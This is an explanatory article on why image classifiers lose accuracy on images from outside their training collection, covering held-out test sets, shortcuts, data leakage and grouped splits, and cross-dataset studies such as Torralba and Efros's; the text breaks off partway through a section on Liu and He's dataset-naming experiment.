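# Why vision models score lower outside the collection they were tested on, and how newly collected test sets measure the gap

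## What a held-out test set measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers usually summarize its quality by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. The test images mostly come from the same collection as the training images, where a collection is a set of images that one group gathered with one procedure. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat, 2026) describes testing and training on the same collection as the most common way to judge a model. When other people photograph the same kinds of things somewhere else, accuracy on their photographs is usually lower. The gap is this difference in percentage points, and it can range from a few points to most of the original score. Whether a gap is surprising depends on what the original accuracy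 estimated.

### Training and splitting

Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs labelled images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. The procedure contains no description of a cow, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label "cow".

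Accuracy on the training images is almost no evidence of how well a model will do on new ones. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a model can score perfectly by memorising every training image with its label, and still have to guess on the next image. Developers therefore hold some images back. In a random split, they shuffle the collection, train on one part (80%, say) and keep the rest as a held-out test set. They often set aside another portion, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the size of the parameter shifts. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that if developers instead adjust settings until the test score looks good, knowledge of the test images leaks into the model.

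### The independence assumption

A held-out score is a sound estimate of future accuracy if the test images and the images the model will be used on, each paired with its label, are all drawn from the same probability distribution, and no draw depends on any other draw or on the model. Statisticians call this assumption "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. The scikit-learn documentation describes it as a single generative process with no memory of past samples.

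Under this assumption, each test image is a trial that succeeds with a probability equal to the model's true accuracy, and the share of successes is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy. The standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test images. Using p = 0.5, where the standard deviation is largest, Dive into Deep Learning calculates that about 2,500 images give a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 10,000 give 95% confidence that the estimate is within one point of the true accuracy. A stricter bound that holds for finite samples without approximation requires about 15,000 images. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

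Two sets of images share a distribution when the same mechanisms generate and sample their data, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Practitioners arrange this for training and test images by splitting them at random. Future images are not part of that split, so people can only assume that they come from the same distribution. Geirhos and colleagues write that this assumption is "rarely justified" in real settings.

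A held-out test score can fail to predict accuracy on future images for two separate reasons. The first is distribution shift, in which the future images come from a different process, such as another camera, another country or a later year. The second is leakage, in which images that depend on one another are split between the training and test sets. Ten photographs of the same bottle, for example, are not ten independent draws. If a random split puts six of them in training and four in the test set, the test partly measures recognition of that bottle.

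Researchers can check for a shift between two sets of images by training a classifier to tell which set an image came from. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the check has found no difference. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports that the official test split of a benchmark of children's chest X-rays failed this check, so the check is worth running before treating a published split as random.

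### A shortcut that a random split cannot reveal

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 95% of the photographs, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. In the other 5%, the backgrounds are swapped. A developer shuffles the collection and holds out 2,000 images.

Suppose a model ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It is right exactly when background and label agree, so it scores 95% on the held-out images, plus or minus about half a point of sampling error. In new photographs of cows and camels, taken where the background is unrelated to the animal, background and label agree half the time. The same model scores 50% on these, which is chance level and 45 points lower. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label within one collection but not outside it.

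Holding out more images does not help, because a larger random sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same 95%. Reshuffling the images does not help either, because every random split has the same 95% agreement in both the training and test sets. Worse, the held-out score can favour the wrong model. The table adds two models. One uses only the animal and errs on 5% of images whatever the background. The other is a mixed model that relies on the background but still recognises 30% of the animals in unusual places.

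| Model | Accuracy where background agrees | Accuracy where it disagrees | Held-out score (95% agree) | New setting (50% agree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Animal only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Mostly background | 100% | 30% | 96.5% | 65% |

A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the mixed model, and would lose 30 points against the animal-only model in the new setting.

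The held-out set contains evidence against the shortcut. About 100 of the 2,000 images show an animal on the "wrong" ground, and the background-only model gets all of them wrong. But to find this, somebody has to suspect the background, label it, and score those images separately. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a similar problem with simple shapes, where an accuracy of 0.94 for a triangle holds only when a square is also in the picture. Some shortcuts are patterns that people can hardly see, so nobody would know how to sort the images.

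A held-out test set can't distinguish between rules that give the same answer on every image in it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images with every star at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when they broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have worked as rules on the original images, so no test on images of that kind could show which one the network had learned.

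### Three parts of a gap

A shortcut is one reason for a gap among several. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who repeated the collection procedure of a famous benchmark to see whether accuracy would hold, wrote the difference between two test results as a sum of three parts. They worked with error rates. In accuracies, with signs arranged so that a drop is positive, the sum is

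gap = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

S is the original held-out test set, drawn from distribution D, and S′ is the new test set, drawn from distribution D′. Researchers measure the model's accuracy on S and S′. Its accuracies on D and D′ are what it would score on unlimited images from the process that produced each test set, so nobody can observe them directly.

A hypothetical model scores 90.0% on its held-out test set and 81.2% on 1,000 new images, a gap of 8.8 points. Its true accuracy is 89.5% on images from the old collection process and 82.0% on images from the new one.

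The adaptivity gap, acc(S) − acc(D), is then 0.5 points. It measures how much the held-out score overstates the model's accuracy because developers used the test set to make choices. Choosing the best-scoring model is enough to produce a gap. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score around 91.8% on 1,000 test images by luck, and the developer will publish that one. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller. The gap also includes ordinary luck in drawing the original test set. Leakage contributes too, even if no one tuned anything, because the model has in effect trained on part of the test set.

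In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured the effect of tuning in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions repeatedly. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part that stays hidden until the end, so the difference between the two scores approximates the adaptivity gap. Even among the best submissions, this difference was typically under one point of accuracy. Most of the competitions with larger gaps had unusual test sets. One had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, so it was effectively a much smaller test. These results are fairly reassuring about tuning, so a gap of ten points on a large, properly shuffled test set needs some other explanation.

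The distribution gap, acc(D) − acc(D′), is the systematic part, and collecting more images from either process does not shrink it. It is 7.5 points in the example. It includes all 45 points of the cow and camel gap, as well as the effects of blurrier photographs, unfamiliar varieties of an object and new cameras. The gap combines the effect of images that are harder for any model (difficulty) with the effect of images that are hard only for a model trained elsewhere (transfer loss), and separating the two takes a further experiment.

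The remaining term, acc(D′) − acc(S′), is sampling error, here 0.8 points. With 1,000 new images and a true accuracy of 82%, one standard deviation is 1.2 points, so an error of 0.8 points is not unusual. With 100 images, the standard deviation would be 3.8 points, and a five-point gap could be mostly noise. Recht and colleagues used 10,000 images for their new ImageNet test set, which keeps the error within one point at 95% confidence and within two points at 99.99%.

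The measured gap gives only the sum of the three parts, any of which can be negative. Sampling error has a known size, but two scores from a single model are not enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues made more progress on separating them by comparing many models of different ages.

### Three kinds of test

Evaluators who distrust a random split have three main alternatives, and each repairs something different.

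A grouped split stays inside the collection but removes leakage by keeping all images of one object, patient, site or device on the same side. The hard part is deciding what counts as a group. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) gives a thorough method for photographs from the web. It assigns each image a key that combines the uploader, the source page, the burst of shots it belongs to and its cluster of near-duplicates, among other things, and lets no key appear in more than one split. Its 467 evaluation images form 192 groups. A split by object still leaves shortcuts, because the new objects appear against backgrounds the model saw in training. Splitting by site or device goes further, since each held-out site is a small change of setting.

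An external test uses images from a source that contributed no training images, such as another group's collection. This takes little work when several groups have already published images with the same labels. Jamróz and colleagues, for example, trained on each of three collections of facial expressions in turn and tested on the other two. A model can't raise its score on the second collection by using a shortcut peculiar to the first. But the two collections differ in many ways at once, often including how the annotators understood the labels, and the second may not resemble the setting where the model will be used.

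The remaining option is a self-made test set, which evaluators gather independently of the training collection to represent a setting they care about. It is the only one of these tests designed around the intended use. It is also expensive and therefore often small, and its makers' choices about what to photograph directly affect the result. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, which is sensible for a research benchmark, but choosing images because models fail on them will understate accuracy in ordinary use.

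Both external options depend on knowing what the model trained on, but evaluators often don't know this for models trained on huge crawls of the web. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats this as a basic change in what benchmarks can show. A published collection may already be in the training data, so new photographs that nobody has put online are safer.

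### Accuracy, AUC and average precision

Accuracy is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. If 95% of the leaves in a test set are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. For tasks such as detecting a disease or a pedestrian, researchers therefore often report how well the model's confidence scores rank images that contain the target above images that don't.

AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Google's *Classification*, part of an online course, explains that 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking, and that AUC does not depend on any cut-off between "yes" and "no". AUC can therefore stay the same in a new hospital even when the cut-off chosen in the old one produces many false alarms there.

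Average precision (AP) gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. At each point down the list, precision is the share of cases flagged so far that are truly positive, and recall is the share of all positives found. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* defines AP as the mean of these precisions, each weighted by the gain in recall at that step. In its example, the ranking runs positive, negative, positive, negative. Precision is 1 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, and each adds half the recall, so AP is 0.83, or 83 on the 0-to-100 scale many papers use. In object detection, where a model must also draw a box around each object it finds, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, and "mean AP" is the average of AP over classes.

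Unlike AUC, AP depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. If each negative in that example is replaced with ten identical ones, AUC stays at 0.75 but AP falls from 0.83 to 0.58, because ten false alarms now rank between the two positives. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing such measures, shows a case with rare positives in which the same predictions have an AUC of 0.95 and an AP of 0.32. A fall in AP between two collections may therefore mean only that positives are rarer in the second, so a comparison needs the prevalence of both.

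## Waste sorting: the same object on both sides of the split

Collections of waste photographs are prone to leakage because photographers usually take several pictures of each item. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, reviewed 30 studies of waste classifiers. Twenty had split the images one by one without grouping them, nine did not describe their split, and none had split by object. Many waste studies report accuracies close to 100%. To measure how much of that accuracy remains on new items, the team built a collection, BanglaWaste-23, and recorded which physical item each image shows.

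### The photographs and the two splits

The team gathered waste from households, student hostels, a canteen and streets in Saidpur, in northern Bangladesh, and medical items such as syringes from a hospital. They photographed each item from different distances and angles, often rearranging it or moving it to another surface between shots. Two Samsung phones took about 94% of the pictures. After screening, the collection held 4,160 images of 172 objects in 23 classes, with about 24 images per object but only 5 to 10 objects per class.

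For the random split, the team shuffled the images and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. As a result, 155 of the 172 objects were on both sides of the split, and most test photographs showed an object that the model had been trained on from another angle.

The object-disjoint split is a grouped split in which each object is a group. The team divided the objects into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once, so each image got one prediction from a model trained on no images of that object. The training sets held about 80% of the images, more than in the random split, so a shortage of training images can't explain a lower score.

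### Scores on familiar and new objects

The main score is macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over all classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class. Eleven of the 13 models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other two were trained from scratch. Jahan and colleagues ran five models under both splits.

| Model | Random split (macro-F1, %) | New objects (macro-F1, %) | Drop (points) |
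|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 100 | 98.82 | 1.18 |
| MobileViTv2, pretrained | 100 | 98.52 | 1.48 |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained | 100 | 97.91 | 2.09 |
| Small custom network, from scratch | 96.87 | 81.42 | 15.45 |
| MobileNetV3-L, from scratch | 98.21 | 79.54 | 18.67 |

The other eight pretrained models scored between 96.0% and 98.6% on new objects.

The two MobileNetV3-L rows are the most informative because the models share the same network design and differ only in pretraining. The version trained from scratch scored only 1.8 points lower than the pretrained one on the random split, but 18.4 points lower on new objects. The two models trained from scratch also missed 11 to 13% of the medical images, compared with less than 1% for the pretrained models. Jahan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of objects, arguing that 5 to 10 bottles are too few for a model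 to learn from scratch what bottles have in common.

The 4,160 images are weaker evidence for the pretrained models' high scores than their number suggests, because a model that misclassifies one photograph of an object tends to misclassify the others too. For example, all 11 pretrained models misclassified every photograph of one potato-peel object. Resampling objects instead of images gave ConvNeXt-T a 95% confidence interval of 94.5% to 99.4%.

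### Two phones and a second city

Thirteen of the 23 classes have photographs from two phones, which allows a comparison within each class. For the three pretrained models that the team checked, accuracy differed between phones by at most 3.6 points in 11 of these classes. In the other two, mango peel and potato peel, it differed by 9.7 to 27.6 points. The peels that were hardest to classify were all photographed with the same phone, so Jahan and colleagues attribute the difference to the peels rather than the phone. The small custom network's accuracy differed more, by 44 points on mango peel and 30 on banana peel. These results don't show how accurate the models would be on photographs from a new phone, because both phones supplied training images.

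A harder test used BDWaste, an older collection from roadsides and dustbins in Dhaka. BDWaste shares 11 classes with BanglaWaste-23, and its images in those classes formed a test set of 1,390. The team trained four models on all of BanglaWaste-23 and scored them on this test set twice, first with all 23 classes as possible answers and then with only the 11 shared ones.

| Model | Accuracy, 23 possible answers | Accuracy, 11 possible answers |
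|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, pretrained | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Small custom network, from scratch | 40.6% | 55.8% |

The 23-way figure is closer to real use, where the absent classes aren't known in advance. But even with 11 possible answers, the pretrained models were 15 to 22 points less accurate in the new city than on new objects from their own collection. Moving to a new city lowered these models' accuracy roughly ten times as much as moving to new objects did. The losses were concentrated in a few classes, and no model recognised any mango peel from Dhaka. Jahan and colleagues suspect that the peels look different in the two collections, but did not test this.

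### Slices and eyes of the same patient

In medical imaging, the repeated object is a patient. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to scan tissue in three dimensions, and researchers often cut the scans into flat slices for training. Neighbouring slices are nearly identical, including their noise. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained the same small network on slices split at random and on splits that kept all slices from a volume or patient on one side. On 3,231 retinal images from 45 people, accuracy was 89.9% with the random split and 60.3% with the grouped one. On breast tissue, an easier task, accuracy was 97.8% with the random split and 93.5% with the grouped one.

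Tampu and colleagues also found leakage in the official split of a widely used retinal collection. In its second version, 92% of the test images came from patients who also appeared in the training set. The network scored 91.1% on this split but 66.9% when they split the collection properly. The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment on brain scans with a similar drop, from 94% accuracy when slices were split at random to 66% when they were split by person.

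The effect can also be small. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied a collection with one photograph of each eye per patient. A random split often puts one of a patient's eyes in the training set and the other in the test set. On such test eyes, a pretrained network trained on the random split scored only about 1.2 AUC points higher than one trained on a split by patient, and on patients new to both networks it scored no higher. Photographs of a person's two eyes share a camera and some anatomy, but they are far less alike than neighbouring slices.

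Test images can leak by sharing a patient with training images, even if no image is copied. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a benchmark of brain-tumour classifiers, compares the same models on the same images under a leaky and a grouped protocol. For models built on frozen pretrained features, the grouped protocol lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 9.6 points on images that had had a copy in training, and by 2.3 to 6.9 points on images that had shared only a patient with it. On images with neither link, accuracy barely changed on average. The same team's earlier estimate of the inflation, less than half a point, was wrong partly because they had compared leaked test images with clean ones from different sources, which also differed in difficulty.

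### Augmentation before splitting

Developers often enlarge their training data by augmentation, adding rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of images. If they augment before splitting the images, copies of one photograph can end up in both the training and test sets. The *RIDGE* checklist, for models that outline structures in medical images, therefore requires splitting first.

There is less evidence on how much this mistake inflates scores. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* describes a breast cancer study that rotated image patches before splitting. F1 was 86.4% on the leaky test set and 77.1% on 30 separate patients, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell only from 85.3% to 84.6%. Other comparisons are even less controlled. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma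 Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, list published accuracies from 77% to 96% on one collection of eye photographs. The highest came from a study that augmented before splitting, but the studies also used different models and images.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR and in malware images

Leakage can also occur when images are collected from the web, where many versions of one picture circulate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which researchers have long used to compare classifiers, consist of web images 32 pixels wide. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found duplicates for 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 ones, nearly all of them in the training set. Most duplicates were the same shot with shifted colours, a different crop or a different scale.

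Such duplicates raise a model's score by roughly the share of test images that have them, multiplied by the model's extra accuracy on those images. The network ResNet-110 had an error rate of 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set, and about 28% on the rest. Since a tenth of the test images had duplicates, this 25-point advantage should lower the overall error by about 2.5 points. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source to make the ciFAIR test sets, the network's error rose by 3.2 points. Across six networks, the average rise was 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The only change in ranking was that two networks swapped places on CIFAR-10, so researchers who had used CIFAR to choose between designs had mostly chosen correctly.

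Some malware benchmarks leak far more. Each image in them is a program's bytes drawn in grey, and a classifier learns to name the program's family or type. Variants of one program share most of their code, so their images can be almost identical. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that 50.6% of the official test images in the MaleVis benchmark had an exact or near duplicate in the training set. They retrained classifiers on seven benchmarks after reducing each group of duplicates to one image. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of them, and the changes on the other two were within the noise. In Malimg, one of those two, about a third of the test images had duplicates, but the benchmark is so easy that the network scored 99% without the duplicates.

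Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set (MaleVis lost 58% of its images), which could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Larson and Leach kept the duplicate-free test set, deleted every other image in the same group as a test image, and trained on everything left, including the remaining copies. These training sets were 1.2 to 2.3 times as large as the duplicate-free ones, but accuracy stayed within 1.3 points on all five benchmarks, so the drop came from the leaked test images. On MalNet-Tiny, for example, accuracy was 70.0% with the extra copies and 70.6% without them, compared with 78.7% under the leaky split.

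### How to find near-duplicates and split by group

1. **Record identities while collecting.** An object or patient number is more reliable than anything that software can reconstruct later. Jahan and colleagues had to reconstruct theirs. They grouped consecutive photographs by visual similarity and then merged groups by eye, and they accept that a few views of one item may still count as separate objects.

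2. **Find exact copies.** Compute a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical data, from the decoded pixels of each image. Hashing the files is not enough. In MalNet-Tiny no two files have the same hash, but 14.9% of the test images are pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image.

3. **Find near-copies.** A perceptual hash gives similar-looking images similar fingerprints. Larson and Leach used 64-bit ones and counted two images as near-duplicates if at most 4 bits differed. Barz and Denzler instead trained a network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image. Training with augmentation makes such features less sensitive to shifts and recolouring.

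4. **Check the matches.** Barz and Denzler went through the pairs by eye, from most to least similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. With a fixed threshold, try several values. On MaleVis the drop in accuracy grew from 3.7 to 7.3 points as the threshold rose from 0 to 8 bits, so the choice affected the size of the drop but not whether there was one.

5. **Merge pairs into groups.** If image A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together, even if A and C don't match. Add the links from known identities, such as a shared patient number.

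6. **Assign whole groups to one side.** To keep the classes balanced, Jahan and colleagues sorted the objects of each class by number of images, put the first five in different folds, and gave each further object to the fold with the fewest images of that class.

7. **Augment the training side only**, and compute confidence intervals by resampling groups.

Without patient numbers, this procedure finds similar images but misses dissimilar images of the same patient. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) adds an analysis that drops the test cases most similar to any training image. This reduces the risk that a patient appears in both the training and test sets, but can't rule it out.

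### What a grouped split leaves in place

A grouped split prevents a model from scoring higher by recognising objects it saw in training. That recognition is useful in a system that will see the same objects again, so a random split is the right test for it. A waste sorter mostly handles new objects, so a grouped split suits it better.

The new objects in a grouped test still come from the same cameras and places as the training images. A model can therefore still rely on shortcuts such as backgrounds, unless the collection has enough phones or sites to group the images by phone or site instead. In BanglaWaste-23, 170 of the 172 objects were photographed indoors, mostly one at a time, whereas a sorting line carries mixed and overlapping waste.

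The same people also label both the training and test images, so a model can score well by reproducing their mistakes. When Sourav and colleagues searched their 5,318 eye photographs for exact copies, they found 464 groups of identical images filed under more than one diagnosis. A grouped split would keep each group on one side, but it wouldn't show which diagnosis was correct. They had no way to tell, so they deleted all 942 images in these groups.

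## Testing on other groups' collections: the 2011 cross-dataset experiment and its successors

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) complained that hardly anyone tested recognition programs on other groups' collections, although a benchmark for detecting pedestrians on roads was an early exception. They ran such tests on six well-known collections. Their results are still useful for learning how to interpret a gap in scores, because Torralba and Efros also reported, for each collection, the score of a model trained on that collection's own images.

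### Guessing where an image came from

Torralba and Efros began with a game called Name That Dataset, in which a player guesses which collection an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the same visual world, players could do no better than chance. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to play the game using hand-designed summaries of each image. It trained on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections and was tested on 300 new images from each. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as the training set grew.

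Some differences between the collections are expected because they were built for different purposes. COIL-100, for example, shows household objects on a black background. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the photographs in five collections. The classifier still identified the right source for 61% of them, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

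### Six collections, tested against each other

The main experiment measured how much such differences lower a classifier's score. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. SUN09 and LabelMe mostly show whole scenes, while Caltech-101 and MSRC mostly show single prominent objects. Each classifier was trained on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without. In each test, it ranked 50 images with a car and 1,000 without by how likely they were to contain one.

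The scores are average precision (AP), and they are comparable across collections because positives make up about 5% of every test. A random ranking would get an AP of about 5. Scores on the home collection are in bold.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
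| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** |

The average AP of car classifiers fell from 53.4 on the collection they were trained on to 27.5 on the others. For person classifiers, it fell from 43.7 to 23.4. Car detectors lost slightly more points than car classifiers, falling from 72.4 to 44.8.

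### Difficulty and transfer loss

When a classifier trained on collection A scores lower on collection B, the score of a classifier trained and tested on B separates difficulty from transfer loss:

gap = [AP(A on A) − AP(B on B)] + [AP(B on B) − AP(A on B)]

The first bracket is difficulty and the second is transfer loss. The next table works this out for five cases.

| Object | Trained on | Tested on | Home AP | New AP | Gap | Difficulty | Transfer loss |
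|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | ImageNet | PASCAL | 57.4 | 36.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 | −0.8 |
| Car | MSRC | ImageNet | 68.4 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 11.0 | 24.8 |
| Car | ImageNet | SUN09 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 46.0 | 29.2 | 16.8 |
| Car | PASCAL | ImageNet | 35.2 | 43.9 | −8.7 | −22.2 | 13.5 |
| Person | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | 20.7 | 76.7 | −56.0 | −78.9 | 22.9 |

The car classifier trained on ImageNet scores 21.4 points lower on PASCAL than on ImageNet. All of this drop comes from PASCAL being harder, since the classifier trained on PASCAL itself scores only 35.2 there, slightly less than the ImageNet-trained one. In contrast, most of the drop from MSRC to ImageNet is transfer loss, which training on suitable images would have avoided. On ImageNet, the MSRC-trained classifier scores 32.6, while the one trained on ImageNet scores 57.4.

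A classifier can score higher on another dataset than on its own and still show transfer loss. The PASCAL-trained classifier scores 8.7 points higher on ImageNet than on PASCAL, but 13.5 points lower on ImageNet than the classifier trained there. A developer who had only the PASCAL-trained classifier's two scores would see no problem.

Differences in difficulty between collections also explain the odd results for "person". The ImageNet-trained person classifier had an AP of 20.7 on ImageNet and an average of 33.9 on the other five collections, a rise that Torralba and Efros list as a drop of −63%. Two easy collections account for the whole rise: the classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC, but averaged only 10.6 on the other three. Its ImageNet score may also be unfairly low. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* that ImageNet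 gives each image a single label, and that people often appear in images labelled as something else. If the classifier correctly finds a person in a picture labelled "umbrella", the test counts it as a false alarm.

Differences in difficulty cancel out in the average over all pairs of collections, because each collection is used as the training set as often as it is used as the new test set. The average drop of 25.9 points for cars is therefore all transfer loss. Caltech-101 contributes a lot to it, since the classifier trained on Caltech-101 scores 96.9 there and those trained on other collections average 39.4. Without Caltech-101, the average drop is 20 points.

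The home-trained classifier is not always a fair reference, though. If B's images share a shortcut, a classifier trained on B can use it but one trained on A can't, so the B-trained classifier's advantage is counted as transfer loss. Leakage within B has the same effect. Some of Caltech-101's 96.9 probably comes from regularities such as its many side views, which would not help on other collections.

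Percentage drops are a poor summary of these results. The ImageNet-trained car classifier scored higher than the PASCAL-trained one on all four collections that neither was trained on. Yet by the measure that Torralba and Efros used, it dropped 40% outside its own collection, while the PASCAL-trained one dropped 7%. Its drop was larger only because it scored higher on its own collection. Tommasi and colleagues make a related objection, that a 75% drop from an AP of 100 means something different from a 75% drop from 25.

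Torralba and Efros also measured transfer loss in training images. For car detection on PASCAL, they estimated that one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 PASCAL examples. PASCAL had 1,250 training examples, so matching the effect of ten times that number would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples. Examples from another collection were always worth less than the test collection's own, but sometimes only slightly less. For car detection on ImageNet, one PASCAL example was worth 0.88 ImageNet examples.

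### Four sources of bias

Most of these collections came from the internet, so why did they differ so much? Torralba and Efros name four likely causes.

Selection bias comes from the kinds of images a dataset's makers look for. A collection of street scenes contains different things from a collection of landscapes, and a keyword search returns only certain kinds of picture. Capture bias comes from how photographers take pictures. They usually put the object in the centre, and in a web search for "mug" almost all the handles pointed to the right.

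Label bias arises because categories are vaguely defined. One annotator writes "grass" and another "lawn", so identical images can end up in different classes. Negative set bias concerns the images without the object. A car classifier learns what a car is partly from training pictures labeled "not a car", and no collection can cover everything that isn't a car. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so without plenty of pictures of rivers and lakes without boats, a boat classifier can learn to detect water instead.

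Torralba and Efros tested only the last of these causes directly. They trained a detector on each collection as before and kept the same test objects, but drew the negative test examples from all six collections instead of one. The number of negatives stayed the same.

| Collection | Car, own negatives | Car, mixed negatives | Person, own negatives | Person, mixed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
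| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

Detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL lost 9 to 15 points, so they mistook some unfamiliar backgrounds and objects for cars or people. Those trained on ImageNet lost nothing, which Torralba and Efros credit to the variety of ImageNet's negatives. They consider Caltech-101 and MSRC too easy for the change to matter.

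Tommasi and colleagues ran the reverse experiment with cows, using features from a deep neural network instead of hand-designed ones. A cow classifier trained on MSRC had an AP of 97.7 on MSRC and averaged 21.3 on three other collections. When they kept the other collections' cows but took the test negatives (pictures without cows) from MSRC, the average rose to 57.3, so the negatives accounted for nearly half of the gap. Part of that effect may arise because MSRC's negatives are probably easier than those of a collection of cluttered scenes.

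Better features did not close the gap between collections. Tommasi and colleagues also trained classifiers for 40 kinds of object on Caltech-256, a larger successor of Caltech-101, and tested them on SUN. With hand-designed features, accuracy fell from 25.2% on Caltech-256 to 9.4% on SUN. With deep features it fell from 73.2% to 20.2%, so deep features more than doubled accuracy on SUN but more than tripled the gap. Most of this larger gap arose because SUN is harder, since a classifier trained on SUN itself reached only 30.1% there.

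### Networks that name the source of web images

Collections have since grown from thousands of images to billions, and their makers have tried to include a wide variety of images. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the Name That Dataset experiment to see whether this had made collections harder to tell apart. They chose three that researchers use to train general-purpose vision models: YFCC, with 100 million photographs from the website Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from across the internet; and DataComp, with a billion images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million images from each.

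The model named the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Liu and He then tried all 20 ways of picking three collections out of six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Accuracy fell below 80% only in the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which were both taken from Common Crawl. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% at the same game, although they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

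Could the network simply have memorised its training images? Memorising can't help with new images unless they are near-copies of old ones, and Liu and He added several controls:

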